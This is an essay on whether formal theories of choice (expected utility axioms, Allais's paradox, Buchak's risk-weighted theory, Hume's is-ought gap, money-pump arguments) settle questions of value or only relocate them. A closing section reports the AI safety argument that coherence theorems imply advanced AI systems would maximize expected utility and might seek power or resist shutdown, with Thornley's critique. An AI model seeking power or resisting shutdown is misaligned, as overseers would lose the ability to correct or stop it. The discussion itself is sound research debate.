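# Whether formal theories of choice settle questions of value or only move them

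## Three formal theories of choice and the dispute about what they settle

Decision theory, social choice theory and deontic logic are three formal theories of choice. Decision theory deals with a single agent who has to choose without knowing how things will turn out. Social choice theory deals with procedures for turning the preferences of a group's members into one ranking or decision. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Theorists in each field derive theorems from axioms, the conditions that a proof takes for granted. Many of these axioms express value judgements, such as that a rational person's preferences fit together in a certain way, or that a group should not overrule its members when they all agree.

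Economists and philosophers use these theorems to argue about normative questions, which concern what is good, right or rational. Some hold that a proof can answer a question of value, while others hold that it only moves the question into the choice of a utility function, a voting rule, or an axiom to give up when several cannot all hold.

### One holiday, three theories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* (2015) introduces the subject with a traveller choosing between holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. She likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. A *preference* is a comparison between options, such as her judgment that Cardiff is more desirable than Bangkok. Decision theorists usually require preferences to satisfy two axioms, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that, of any two options, she finds at least one to be at least as good as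 the other. Transitivity means that if she finds Bangkok at least as good as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as good as Bangkok, then she finds Cardiff at least as good as Amsterdam.

If her preferences over a finite list of options meet both axioms, one can give each option a number so that the better-liked option always has the higher number. Such an assignment is a *utility function*. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 would work for the three cities, and so would 0, 1 and 500. Conversely, if such numbers exist, the preferences are complete and transitive. Together, these two results form the simplest *representation theorem*, a proof that preferences obey certain axioms if and only if one can describe them as maximizing some quantity.

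Utilities that record only the order of a person's preferences are not enough to rank options that involve chance. An even chance of two options with utilities 2 and 4 has an average utility of 3, while an even chance of two options with utilities 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which is now the higher of the two. In 1926 Frank Ramsey proposed solving this problem by asking people about *lotteries*, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed the idea. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. This weighted average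 is the *expected utility* of the lottery. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has utility 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on either scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives axioms under which all of a person's preferences among lotteries fit this pattern.

Now suppose three friends are travelling together. In his Nobel lecture, Amartya Sen (1999) described the central question of social choice theory as how anyone can reach "cogent aggregative judgments about the society" when its members differ so much in their preferences and circumstances. An *aggregation rule* turns the friends' individual rankings into a group ranking. The *Pareto condition* is the modest requirement that if all three friends prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, the group's ranking must put Cardiff above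 Bangkok. Adding up the friends' utilities is more ambitious, and it is difficult because each friend's scale has its own zero and unit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two people can have the same preferences over every city and every lottery, even if one loves Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. Adding their numbers requires an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement of how large one person's gain or loss is relative to another's. The best-known results in the field are *impossibility theorems*, which prove that no rule satisfies every condition on a list. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which Sen (2008) treats as the foundation of the subject in *Social choice*, covers four conditions, including the Pareto condition.

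Suppose, finally, that the traveller has promised to visit her sister in Cardiff. Deontic logicians write O for "it ought to be the case that", so her obligation is O(she goes to Cardiff). On the standard account, this is true when she goes to Cardiff in every ideal world, meaning every possible situation in which everything is as it ought to be. The operator P, for permission, requires only that she go in at least one ideal world. This theory assigns no numbers to the options, and the promise rules out Bangkok however good its temples are. The hard cases arise when rules interact, as in Roderick Chisholm's puzzle about what a person ought to do after breaking one.

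### Settling, relocating, distorting

A theorem *settles* a normative question when the answer follows from premises that nearly everyone accepts. It *relocates* the question when the answer depends on a premise or a parameter as disputed as the question itself.

The friends' holiday can go either way. If all three prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, the Pareto condition puts Cardiff first, and hardly anyone would quarrel with it. If two of them mildly prefer Cardiff and the third would be miserable there, a sum of utilities also gives an answer, but only after someone has decided how much misery outweighs two mild preferences. That was what they were arguing about. (The definitions leave "nearly everyone" vague, and the same theorem may settle one question while it relocates the one next to it.)

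A third position is that putting a question of value into formal terms can change it into a different question. Putnam (2004) argued for this in *The Collapse of the Fact Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* with the case of Theresa, who is torn between a sensual life and an ascetic religious one. If she chose the sensual life, she would prefer A to B as her lover. But she has formed no preference between the religious life and a sensual life with either lover, and she does not regard them as equally good, so her preferences violate completeness.

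A decision theorist can argue against Theresa that, since she has no preference between life with A and the religious life, she cannot complain if someone hands her the religious life. She also has no preference between the religious life and life with B, so she cannot complain at a second swap. She has then consented to each step of a move from A to B, which she likes less. Putnam answered that Theresa wants a life she has chosen herself, so handing her any of the three gives her nothing she values. He wrote that to treat ways of life as commodities that might simply arrive is to "blind one to the most elementary facts about the moral life". An economist who heard the argument replied that it is irrational for Theresa to care who makes the decision. The economist seems to concede a good deal here, since, as Putnam noted, the theory is supposed to be neutral between values, and caring who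 decides is one of Theresa's values.

Decision theorists have ways to accommodate such cases. Many now ask only that a person's preferences be *extendible*, meaning that she could complete them without breaking the other axioms. Theorists can also describe the options more fully. *What are axiomatizations good for?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2019) discusses Sen's example of a man who likes apples but always takes the second largest to avoid looking greedy. His choice depends on what else is in the bowl, so no utility function over apples alone fits it, but one does if his reputation counts as part of the outcome.

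But then someone has to decide what may count as part of an outcome. Buchak (2009), in a review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, explains the difficulty using John Broome's principle that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. To apply the principle, one must already know which preferences are rational, which is what the theory was meant to determine. So the repair answers the charge of distortion, but it moves the disputed judgement into the description of the options.

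Mongin, in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, describes how economists usually handle the Pareto condition. They define it in terms of individual preferences, and then add, as a separate value judgement, that what is better by this definition is better for society. Arrow handled his conditions in the same way. But definition and value judgement cannot be cleanly separated for what philosophers call thick concepts, such as "courageous" or (in economics) "just", which describe and evaluate at the same time. If "courageous" meant "in line with the normally accepted standards of courage", Putnam observes, Socrates would contradict himself by complaining that the accepted standards confuse courage with rashness. Replacing "just" with a measure of income equality runs the same risk, since a theorem about the measure may not settle the question about justice.

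Jessica Hullman argues against the third position in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*. She says that people who reject the formal theory usually judge decisions anyway, and so rely on an unstated idea of what the decision was for. She and her colleagues found many papers on AI-assisted decisions that reported how good the decisions were without defining what anyone was trying to optimize. When people don't agree on a single utility function, she suggests trying several and comparing the results. This is a fair answer to critics who intend to judge decisions anyway, but it helps Theresa less, because she is still trying to find out what she wants and has no utility function to write down yet.

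### Hume's gap and Prior's tea-drinkers

The general argument that formal theories only move questions of value goes back to David Hume. In the *Treatise* of 1739 he complained that writers on morals pass without notice from what is to what ought to be, although it seems "altogether inconceivable, how this new relation can be a deduction from others". Pattanaik (2019) applies the point to welfare economics. If people are healthier, freer and better educated in one state of society than in another, it does not follow that the first state is better in any respect, unless one adds that it is good for people to be healthy, free and educated. The argument needs this premise even if it is too obvious to state. Because a theorem is a valid deduction, one that ends in a conclusion about what to choose must rest on a value judgement, either among the axioms or in the way someone reads their terms.

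Logicians have challenged this principle. In 1960 Arthur Prior produced counterexamples that use only elementary logic, and Pigden (2025), in a review of Gillian Russell's *Barriers to Entailment*, lays out the most famous. "Tea-drinking is common in England" entails "Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be ...". If the either-or sentence is moral, a moral conclusion follows from a plain fact. If it is not, then combining it with another non-moral sentence, "Tea-drinking is not common in England", entails that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Either way, a moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises. Beall (2011), in *A neglected reply to Prior's dilemma*, states the dilemma for any factual sentence and any "ought" sentence.

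Pigden's own reply, in 1989, was that the moral clause in the first inference contributes nothing to its validity, since the inference remains valid if the clause is replaced with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs". Gerhard Schurz later proved a similar result for systems of deontic logic. In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell instead uses the ideal worlds. A sentence is normative if it can go from true to false when all the facts of a situation stay fixed and only which worlds count as ideal changes. By this test, "all New Zealanders ought to be shot" is normative, while "tea-drinking is common in England" stays true whichever worlds count as ideal.

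Suppose the premises are true and contain nothing normative, and some change in which worlds count as ideal would make the conclusion false. The premises stay true under that change, so there is a possible situation with true premises and a false conclusion, and the inference is invalid. Non-normative premises therefore never entail a normative conclusion unless they guarantee it whichever worlds count as ideal. Prior's first inference falls under this exception because, where tea-drinking is common, the either-or sentence is true whatever is ideal. His second inference has normative premises after all, because once tea-drinking is uncommon, the truth of the either-or sentence depends entirely on its moral half.

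Some critics focus on the exception. Most philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", and in 1964 George Mavrodes pointed out that, by contraposition, it follows from the fact that someone cannot do a thing that it is not the case that she ought to. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, holds that Hume's Law is false because "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". Russell's logic makes both inferences valid, and both fall under the exception in her theorem. If no possible world contains the act, no selection of ideal worlds can contain it either. Her remaining disagreement with Vranas seems to be over whether the unrestricted law was ever the version worth defending.

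The exception applies to impossibility theorems in the theory of choice, which prove that no rule can meet every condition on some list. By Mavrodes's inference, no group is then obligated to adopt a rule that meets them all. This conclusion is normative, and it needs no value premise apart from "ought implies can". But it is limited, because it does not show which condition to drop.

Maitzen wants more, namely a valid, nontrivial derivation of "ought" from "is" with true premises. His premises include either-or statements that he thinks are far less contentious than Schurz's example, "Either Susan is already married or Susan should marry". If such a statement plays the same role as Prior's does in the second inference, the premises would count as normative under Russell's test. Maitzen would then have shown instead that a value premise can be nearly beyond dispute, which is still of interest.

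Hume's gap guarantees that some value judgement is among the premises, but this is not enough to establish relocation. The judgement must also be as contentious as the verdict it supports, and Pattanaik's premise about health and education plainly is not. The gap also does not put values beyond argument. As Pigden stresses, Russell proves in the same way that particular cases do not entail general laws, and that premises about the past do not entail substantive conclusions about the future. Nobody infers from this that claims about the future are neither true nor false.

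### When the premises are easier to believe than the conclusion

The case that formal theories settle questions of value starts from that opening. Gilboa and colleagues use the word axiomatization for a theorem that equates a rule for making decisions with conditions on choices one could in principle observe. They write that many people, if told to maximize a utility function, will suspect an excess of mathematics, especially where emotions are involved, but most of the same people will agree that their preferences should be complete and transitive. The theorem proves that the two requests are equivalent. They call axiomatizations "rhetorical devices" as praise, because by rhetoric they mean reasoning that truly convinces a person and that she might use herself in the next debate. Their historical example is the debate over expected utility between 1948 and 1951. Paul Samuelson, Jacob Marschak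 and Harry Markowitz at first gave the theory no special status. Arguments from the axioms, many of them in letters from Leonard Savage, changed their minds when there was hardly any evidence on how well the theory would work.

But because the axioms and the rule are equivalent, a person who is sure the rule is wrong has a reason to give up an axiom, and the proof doesn't determine whether she should do that or accept the rule. Gilboa and colleagues compare a successful axiomatization to a framing effect, in which a rule that looked unreasonable in one form looks compelling in another. On their account, a person's behavior is rational if she does not wish to change it after someone has shown her its analysis. Some people understand Savage's axioms and still decline to follow them on global warming, because any starting probability would seem arbitrary to them. By this standard they are not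 irrational. Whether a theorem settles a question therefore depends partly on who changes their mind after seeing the proof.

The case that theorems settle questions of value is stronger when they rule out positions. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that threatens 600 lives. One pair of options was to save 200 people for certain, or to take a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. The other pair was to lose 400 lives for certain, or to take a 1/3 chance of losing none and a 2/3 chance of losing all 600. The two pairs differ only in wording, but people tended to prefer the certain option in the first and the gamble in the second. No utility function over numbers of survivors fits both answers, and few people would want to defend the combination once they had seen it, though they could still defend either answer alone.

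The theorem about complete and transitive preferences rules out views in the same way. Suppose the most striking difference between cars A and B is speed, between B and C safety, and between A and C beauty. Larry Temkin and others see no reason why a person's preferences among the three should not then run in a circle. Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better". The theorem excludes a compromise on which preferences run in a circle and a single scale of value still lies behind them, but it does not settle which side is right.

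The remaining issue is what can happen after a question of value has been moved. The economist Lionel Robbins thought that when people disagree about ends rather than means, there is no room for argument and it is "a case of thy blood or mine". Sen (1967), in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments*, answered him with a distinction that Putnam quotes at length. A value judgement is *basic* for a person if no conceivable revision of her factual beliefs would make her revise it, and otherwise it is *non-basic*. For example, someone may hold that a rise in national income indicates a better economic situation. If he would not think so when the poor had become poorer and the rich a lot richer, his judgement is non-basic, and facts bear on it. Someone pressed like this may retreat to a deeper principle, such as from limiting the money supply to avoiding inflation, which can be tested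 too. Sen concluded that some value judgements can be shown to be non-basic but none can be shown to be basic, because nobody has considered every possible state of the facts.

Axioms are open to the same test. A person may accept the Pareto condition without reservation, then hesitate on hearing that the three friends all prefer Cardiff only because each has misread the weather forecast. In that case the condition was non-basic for her, at least in the form she first accepted. So a dispute that moves from a conclusion to an axiom can still be argued with reasons, or at least nobody can prove that it can't. This weakens the pessimism that often comes with the relocation claim, but it does not refute the claim, because an argument that can continue has not yet produced an answer.

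### Three questions to put to a theorem

Formal theories of choice don't always settle questions of value, and they don't always just move them, so one has to look at particular theorems and how people use them. It helps to ask which value judgements were assumed, what the proof ruled out, what choice remained, and who made it.

Value judgements enter through the axioms and also in less visible places. Buchak distinguishes the mathematical core of decision theory from the additions it needs before anyone can use it: what utility measures, how finely to divide up outcomes, and how a person's choices at one time should constrain her choices at another. Gilboa and colleagues similarly warn that the names of formal terms can mislead. People may obey the axioms perfectly and always prefer the better-paid job, yet pursuing riches may not make them happy. Inferring "better for her" from "higher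 utility" therefore requires a separate premise.

The least controversial part of a proof is usually what it rules out, but this is easy to overstate. A proof that certain conditions cannot all hold together does not refute any one of them. Similarly, a representation theorem excludes some patterns of preference without settling which of the permitted patterns anyone should have.

Somebody makes the remaining choice even when nobody discusses it. If the three friends add up their utilities, they need a rate of exchange between one friend's scale and another's. Asking each friend to score the cities from 0 to 10 already sets that rate, because it treats the distance between best and worst as equal for all three. The friend who drew up the score sheet made that choice, perhaps without noticing.

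## One person's choices under risk: the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, from the 1940s, is the best-known argument for maximizing expected utility. It concerns a single person who chooses between lotteries with known probabilities. Two of its four axioms are completeness and transitivity, applied here to lotteries. The other two are about how a person's preferences between simple options carry over to lotteries.

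### Independence, continuity and the theorem

Suppose a person finds B at least as good as A, and there are two lotteries. The first gives her B with probability p and some third thing, C, otherwise. The second gives her A with probability p and C otherwise. *Independence* requires her to find the first lottery at least as good as the second, whatever C is. The idea is that C is equally likely in both, so it shouldn't affect her choice.

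*Continuity* requires that if she ranks B between A and C, there is some lottery over A and C that she finds exactly as good as B. So no outcome may be so bad that she would refuse any chance of it, however small, in exchange for a very likely improvement.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if she ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit. If u works, so does a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does.

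A sketch of the proof shows what each axiom contributes. Suppose the best prize is $100 and the worst is nothing, and give them utilities 1 and 0. Continuity implies that some chance of winning $100 is as good to her as $36 for certain, and that chance is the utility of $36, just as 3/4 was the utility of Bangkok. Independence implies that she likes any lottery just as much if that chance of $100 replaces $36 as a prize. Replacing every prize this way leaves one overall chance of $100, which equals the sum of each prize's probability times its utility. She prefers the lottery with the higher chance, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

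The axioms don't determine what chance of $100 should be as good as $36. Take two people, one with the utility function u = x for x dollars and the other with u = √x, and offer each of them $36 for certain or a coin toss for $100 or nothing. For the first person the coin toss has an expected utility of 1/2 × 100 = 50, against 36 for the sure sum, so she gambles. For the second it has an expected utility of 1/2 × √100 = 5, against √36 = 6, so he takes the money. Both obey all four axioms, and they would disagree in the same way about any sure sum between $25 and $50. With other utility functions, a person could be indifferent between the coin toss and any sum from just above nothing to just below $100. Someone who asks how much risk is worth taking therefore gets no answer from the theorem until he has supplied a utility function. (John Harsanyi later used these same numbers in an argument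 for adding up different people's utilities.)

The continuity axiom excludes some moral views. Many people feel that no chance of death, however small, would be worth $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. That is a good reply to someone thinking about her own safety, but less obviously a reply to someone who believes that one must never kill an innocent person, whatever is at stake. Her view faces a different problem, since a great many ordinary acts carry some tiny chance of killing someone. Some philosophers who favour a precautionary approach to climate policy also reject continuity, and rank avoiding catastrophe above every ordinary gain.

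In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends the axiom by considering what such people would pay. If any chance of a catastrophe outweighs every ordinary loss, a person would pay the same fixed sum to remove a one-in-ten chance of it, a one-in-a-billion chance, or any smaller one. Gustafsson finds this fanatical, but he concedes in a footnote that an infinite difference between outcomes might justify it. His argument is therefore most persuasive to people who already believe that no outcome is infinitely worse than another, which is close to the point in dispute.

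### Allais's two choices

Independence has attracted the most famous objection, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Later researchers mostly treated it as evidence that people don't behave as the theory predicts. But Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasizes that Allais was making a normative argument, about "the rational man" and not the "real man".

Allais's two choices are easiest to follow with an urn of 100 numbered balls, from which someone draws one. The prizes are in millions of francs.

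| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to play safe in the first choice and take the risk in the second, and many people agree. In the first choice, one option guarantees a fortune, and taking even a 1% chance of losing it seems foolish. In the second, the person will probably win nothing anyway, so she may as well try for the larger prize.

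No utility function fits this pair of choices. If she prefers the safe option in the first, then

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

If she prefers the risky option in the second, then

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100).

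This is the reverse of the first result.

The clash comes from independence. Without the last column of the table, both choices are between 100 million for certain and a lottery with a 10/11 chance of 500 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Allais's first choice mixes each of these options with an 89% chance of 100 million, and his second mixes each with an 89% chance of nothing. According to independence, what the person gets on balls 12–100 should make no difference, because within each choice both options give her the same thing on those balls. Allais disagreed, holding that a 1% chance of nothing matters more when it is the only chance of nothing than when it is added to an 89% chance.

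### "Nothing, when I could have had a sure fortune"

Defenders of the axioms can reply that the table leaves out regret. If she takes the risky option in the first choice and ball 11 comes up, she gets nothing when she could have had a sure 100 million, and she will regret it. Suppose one lists this as a separate outcome from plain nothing, with its own utility, r. The first inequality becomes 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 r, and it no longer contradicts the second. For example, if 500 million has utility 1, 100 million has utility 0.9 and plain nothing has utility 0, then both of Allais's choices maximize expected utility as long as r is below −0.1.

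But the same move would rescue any preferences at all, and an axiom that nobody can violate is no use as advice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, gives the example of someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. These preferences violate transitivity unless "onion when the alternative was pineapple" and "onion when the alternative was mushroom" count as different pizzas. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, trace the worry back to the early debates. Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that "no longer is zero the same as zero", and Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that without constraints on how one interprets the outcomes, the theory becomes empty both as a description of behaviour and as a norm.

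Broome's principle, that outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other, would limit this. Baccelli and Mongin object that "rational" is ambiguous here. It may mean only that the preference fits the person's other preferences, in which case very few differences would fail the test. Or it may mean that the preference is itself justified, and then one has to decide whether avoiding regret justifies giving up a chance at 500 million. James Dreier had also argued that even if regret could justify the choices, this particular person may not have been thinking about regret, so her violation of the axiom would be real. One could ask her, but Baccelli and Mongin doubt that people facing Allais's choices would recognize their own thinking in the theorist's revised table.

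Their main complaint is that hardly anyone works the redescription out in full. If regret matters on ball 11, it should matter on balls 1–10 as well, where a person who played safe has missed 500 million. And regret, as theorists usually define it, compares what a person got with what the other option would have given her *on the same ball*. On ball 11 the risky option pays nothing and the safe one pays 100 million in the first choice, and exactly the same is true in the second. So a rule for avoiding regret that works ball by ball gives the same advice both times, and it can't produce Allais's pair. (Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's regret theory can, but only on the assumption that separate draws decide the competing lotteries.)

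Disappointment is a better explanation, because it depends on how a person's prize compares with what the same option would have paid on other balls. The risky option is worth 139 million on average in the first choice and only 50 million in the second, so drawing a zero is more disappointing in the first. Baccelli and Mongin show that a very cautious person who uses David Bell's theory of disappointment will choose as Allais recommended. But in this theory the value of a prize on one ball depends on the prizes on the others, which the independence axiom was supposed to rule out. A worked-out theory cannot both keep the axiom and explain the choices, so they conclude that sooner or later "one must pick one's camp".

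Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher, would instead keep the rule of maximizing expected utility, let utility depend on more than material goods, and put the constraints on the utility function. He also suspects that people use the name "decision theory" for different projects, and he seems to be right. His approach has no obvious flaw as a way to describe what somebody wants. But to tell people when they have chosen badly, we would have to rely on the constraints on the utility function, which need their own defence.

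Redescription sometimes helps. In a simplified version of Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds one red ball and two others, each of them black or yellow in an unknown mix. People tend to bet on red rather than black, but on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite. Baccelli and Mongin find that it helps here to separate uncertainty about which balls are in the urn from uncertainty about which ball comes out. Suppose the urn is equally likely to hold two black balls, one of each, or two yellow. A bet on red then has a 1/3 chance of winning in every case, while a bet on black has a chance of 2/3, 1/3 or 0. If a person takes the square root of each of these chances before averaging them, red scores 0.58 and black 0.46. By the same method "black or yellow" scores 0.82 and "red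 or yellow" 0.80, so she makes both of Ellsberg's choices. Independence, in the form that applies here, holds for each kind of uncertainty taken alone but fails for the two together, so even this redescription changes the theory a little.

### Buchak's rival axioms

Another option is to leave the outcomes alone and change the axioms. In 2013 Lara Buchak proposed a theory in which a person has a *risk function* as well as a utility function. To value a lottery, the person starts with the utility of the worst prize and adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by the risk function applied to the chance of doing at least that well. In expected utility theory the weight is the chance itself, but a cautious person might use its square.

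Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the prize in millions, and she weights each increase in utility by the square of her chance of getting it. In Allais's first choice, the safe option is worth √100 = 10 to her. The risky option offers a 99% chance of at least 100 million, including a 10% chance of 500 million, so it is worth 0.99² × 10 + 0.10² × (22.4 − 10), or about 9.9, and she chooses the safe one. In the second choice, the safer option offers an 11% chance of 100 million and is worth 0.11² × 10 = 0.12. The riskier one offers a 10% chance of 500 million and is worth 0.10² × 22.4 = 0.22, so she chooses it. This is the pattern of choices in Allais's example, and she makes them even though winning nothing has the same utility, zero, in every option.

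Buchak's theory also has a representation theorem. Her axioms are essentially those of Leonard Savage, whose version of expected utility theory derives both a person's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences. The difference is that Buchak replaces his counterpart of independence with a weaker condition. Both theories therefore have an axiomatic foundation. A person can use the two theorems to see exactly where the theories differ, but not to decide which axiom to accept. Buchak's theory also leaves her more to choose, since she needs a risk function as well as a utility function.

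One argument for independence does not depend on the axiom seeming plausible. Suppose someone draws Allais's ball and first announces only whether it is one of balls 12–100. If it isn't, the person chooses between 100 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of 500 million. Taking the sure money would depart from the plan she preferred in Allais's second choice, and taking the chance would depart from the plan she preferred in his first. So in one of those two situations, she would pay beforehand to have her later choice taken away. Peter Hammond argued that only people who maximize expected utility always avoid this position.

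Edward McClennen and others replied that a rational person can make a plan and stick to it, a policy they call *resolute choice*. Buchak accepts some of the unwelcome consequences, and has defended paying to avoid free information. Most people who hear of Hammond's result probably feel some pressure from it, but that pressure comes from a further norm about how a person's choices at different times should fit together.

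### A money pump for completeness

A *money pump* is a series of trades, each in line with a person's preferences, that leaves her worse off by her own standards than if she had refused them all. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, describes the simplest kind. A man about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza pays a penny to switch to pineapple, which he prefers. He then accepts free switches to onion and back to mushroom, preferring each to the one before, and ends up with the slice he started with and a penny less.

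Money-pumping someone with incomplete preferences is harder. Suppose she has a Fabergé egg and could swap it for her long-lost wedding album, and she prefers neither to the other. If she is indifferent, adding a dollar to either side would make her prefer that side. If the extra dollar wouldn't change anything, she has what philosophers call a *preferential gap*, and her preferences violate completeness. Putnam's Theresa has such a gap.

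In 1997 Ruth Chang suggested a pump for such people that works like the two swaps in the argument against Theresa. If the owner of the egg swaps it for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg less one dollar, she has lost a dollar for nothing. But she could equally well refuse at each step, so an exploiter could not count on her to make both swaps.

Gustafsson set out to build a version in which the owner of the egg has no choice. He first argues that she should stop if going on might leave her with something worse than she could have now and can't leave her with anything she prefers. He then gives her four decisions in a row, and she knows about all of them in advance.

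1. She can stop with the egg less $1, or go on.
2. She can stop with the egg less $2, or go on.
3. She can stop with the album, or go on.
4. She must take either the egg or the album less $1.

She reasons backwards from the fourth step, where she might take either option, since she prefers neither. At the third step she would stop with the album, because going on might leave her with the album less $1 and can't give her anything she prefers to the album. At the second step she is in effect choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and again she might take either. Going on at the first step could therefore leave her with the egg less $2, which is worse than the egg less $1, or with the album, which she doesn't prefer to the egg less $1. So she stops at once and pays a dollar for an egg she could have kept for free by going on to the end.

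The argument is ingenious, and it needs many premises. Gustafsson lists ten, one of which is that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on the options still open.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, blocks the money pump with a policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Someone who follows it will not take the album minus $1 at the fourth step, because she turned down the album at the third. She can go past the first two offers knowing she will end up with the egg or the album, and she loses nothing.

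Thornley also proves that the policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades and her own later choices. Suppose it did. She has turned down A and must now choose between B and C, where B is worse than A. The policy rules out B, so she must take C, although she prefers B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. But she would have foreseen that both options were worse than A, and so would have kept A.

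Gustafsson had already considered a similar policy, and he thinks rationality can't require it. At the fourth step, the reason for refusing the album less $1 was that she could have had the album itself. But the album is no longer available, so the lost opportunity is a sunk cost. Nothing about her present options gives her a reason to refuse.

One might also say that the policy effectively gives her a preference, since after turning down the egg she will always choose the album over the egg less $1. Gustafsson makes a related point, that people who escape a pump by revising their preferences have conceded that the old ones were defective. But Thornley's agent hasn't quite revised hers. If she were offered the album or the egg less $1 with no history of refusals, she might still take either. If she has acquired a preference, it is against "the egg less $1 when I could have had the egg", which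 is a redescribed outcome like the zero with regret. Gustafsson rejects such preferences because he thinks it irrational to care about a lost opportunity for its own sake. So his argument for completeness, too, depends on a view about what a person may reasonably care about.

I think Thornley has the better of this exchange on the question that interests him, which is what capable AI systems will do.

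For that purpose, it is enough that a system could follow the policy and lose nothing by doing so. Nobody has to show that rationality requires it. A system can avoid these losses either by having complete preferences or by keeping to the policy, and the losses alone are no reason to expect one rather than the other.

### Whether there are coherence theorems

The dispute matters to people who work on AI safety because many of them have used certain "coherence theorems" to argue that advanced AI systems would maximize expected utility, and might then seek power or resist being shut down. The theorems are supposed to show that an agent which doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes follow a *dominated* strategy, meaning one that is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. According to the argument, advanced AI systems would avoid such strategies.

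Thornley examined the theorems that people cite for the claim that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies, and found that none of them establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. It shows that preferences satisfying four axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but a separate argument is needed to show that an agent will satisfy the axioms. The complete class theorem does mention dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so if his argument for completeness fails, they don't apply to an agent with preferential gaps.

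The dispute is partly about the term "coherence theorems", which Yudkowsky uses for a large family of results that each link avoiding some self-defeating behaviour to some consistency property. Such results exist. But the inference from "not self-defeating" to "maximizes expected utility" needs all four axioms at once, and Thornley's criticism of that inference is correct.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that very little follows even if an agent does maximize expected utility, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates his construction with a creature that twitches on the ground. The utility function assigns 1 to whatever the creature actually does in each situation and 0 to anything else. The creature then maximizes its utility perfectly, though nobody would say it was pursuing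 a goal.

The construction is valid, and it is the most extreme form of redescription, since it treats an agent's entire history as a single outcome. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay, replies that behaviour isn't coherent just because an outside observer can rationalize it in this way. A creature's own aims may conflict, and it then serves those aims badly however someone else describes its behaviour.

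Yudkowsky's examples have force for the same reason: he says at the outset what the agent cares about. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she wants apples at all, she has done worse than if she had stayed at home. A utility function that rewarded her for making exactly these trades would fit what she did, but it would be no comfort to her. (Researchers who test language models against the axioms face a similar decision about what to count as an outcome.)

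His other example is a hospital administrator called Robert. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers asked people to imagine that Robert could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on the hospital's other needs, and most of them were angry with him for even considering the question. Yudkowsky adds other ways to spend the money: a dialysis machine that would save 3 lives for $100,000, and hygiene training for nurses that would save 100 for $10,000. If Robert buys the transplant instead of these two, he saves 1 life for $1,000,000 when he could have saved 103 for $110,000. If he cares only about the number of lives saved, then to avoid such mistakes he has to act as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he finds the idea repugnant.

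This is a real constraint, and it may well surprise the people who were angry with him. It depends on the premise that Robert wants to save as many lives as possible, which Yudkowsky says he hasn't proved. If Robert instead valued one ten-year-old as much as five seventy-year-olds, he would have to trade off young and old patients at that rate throughout the hospital, and he would be just as coherent.

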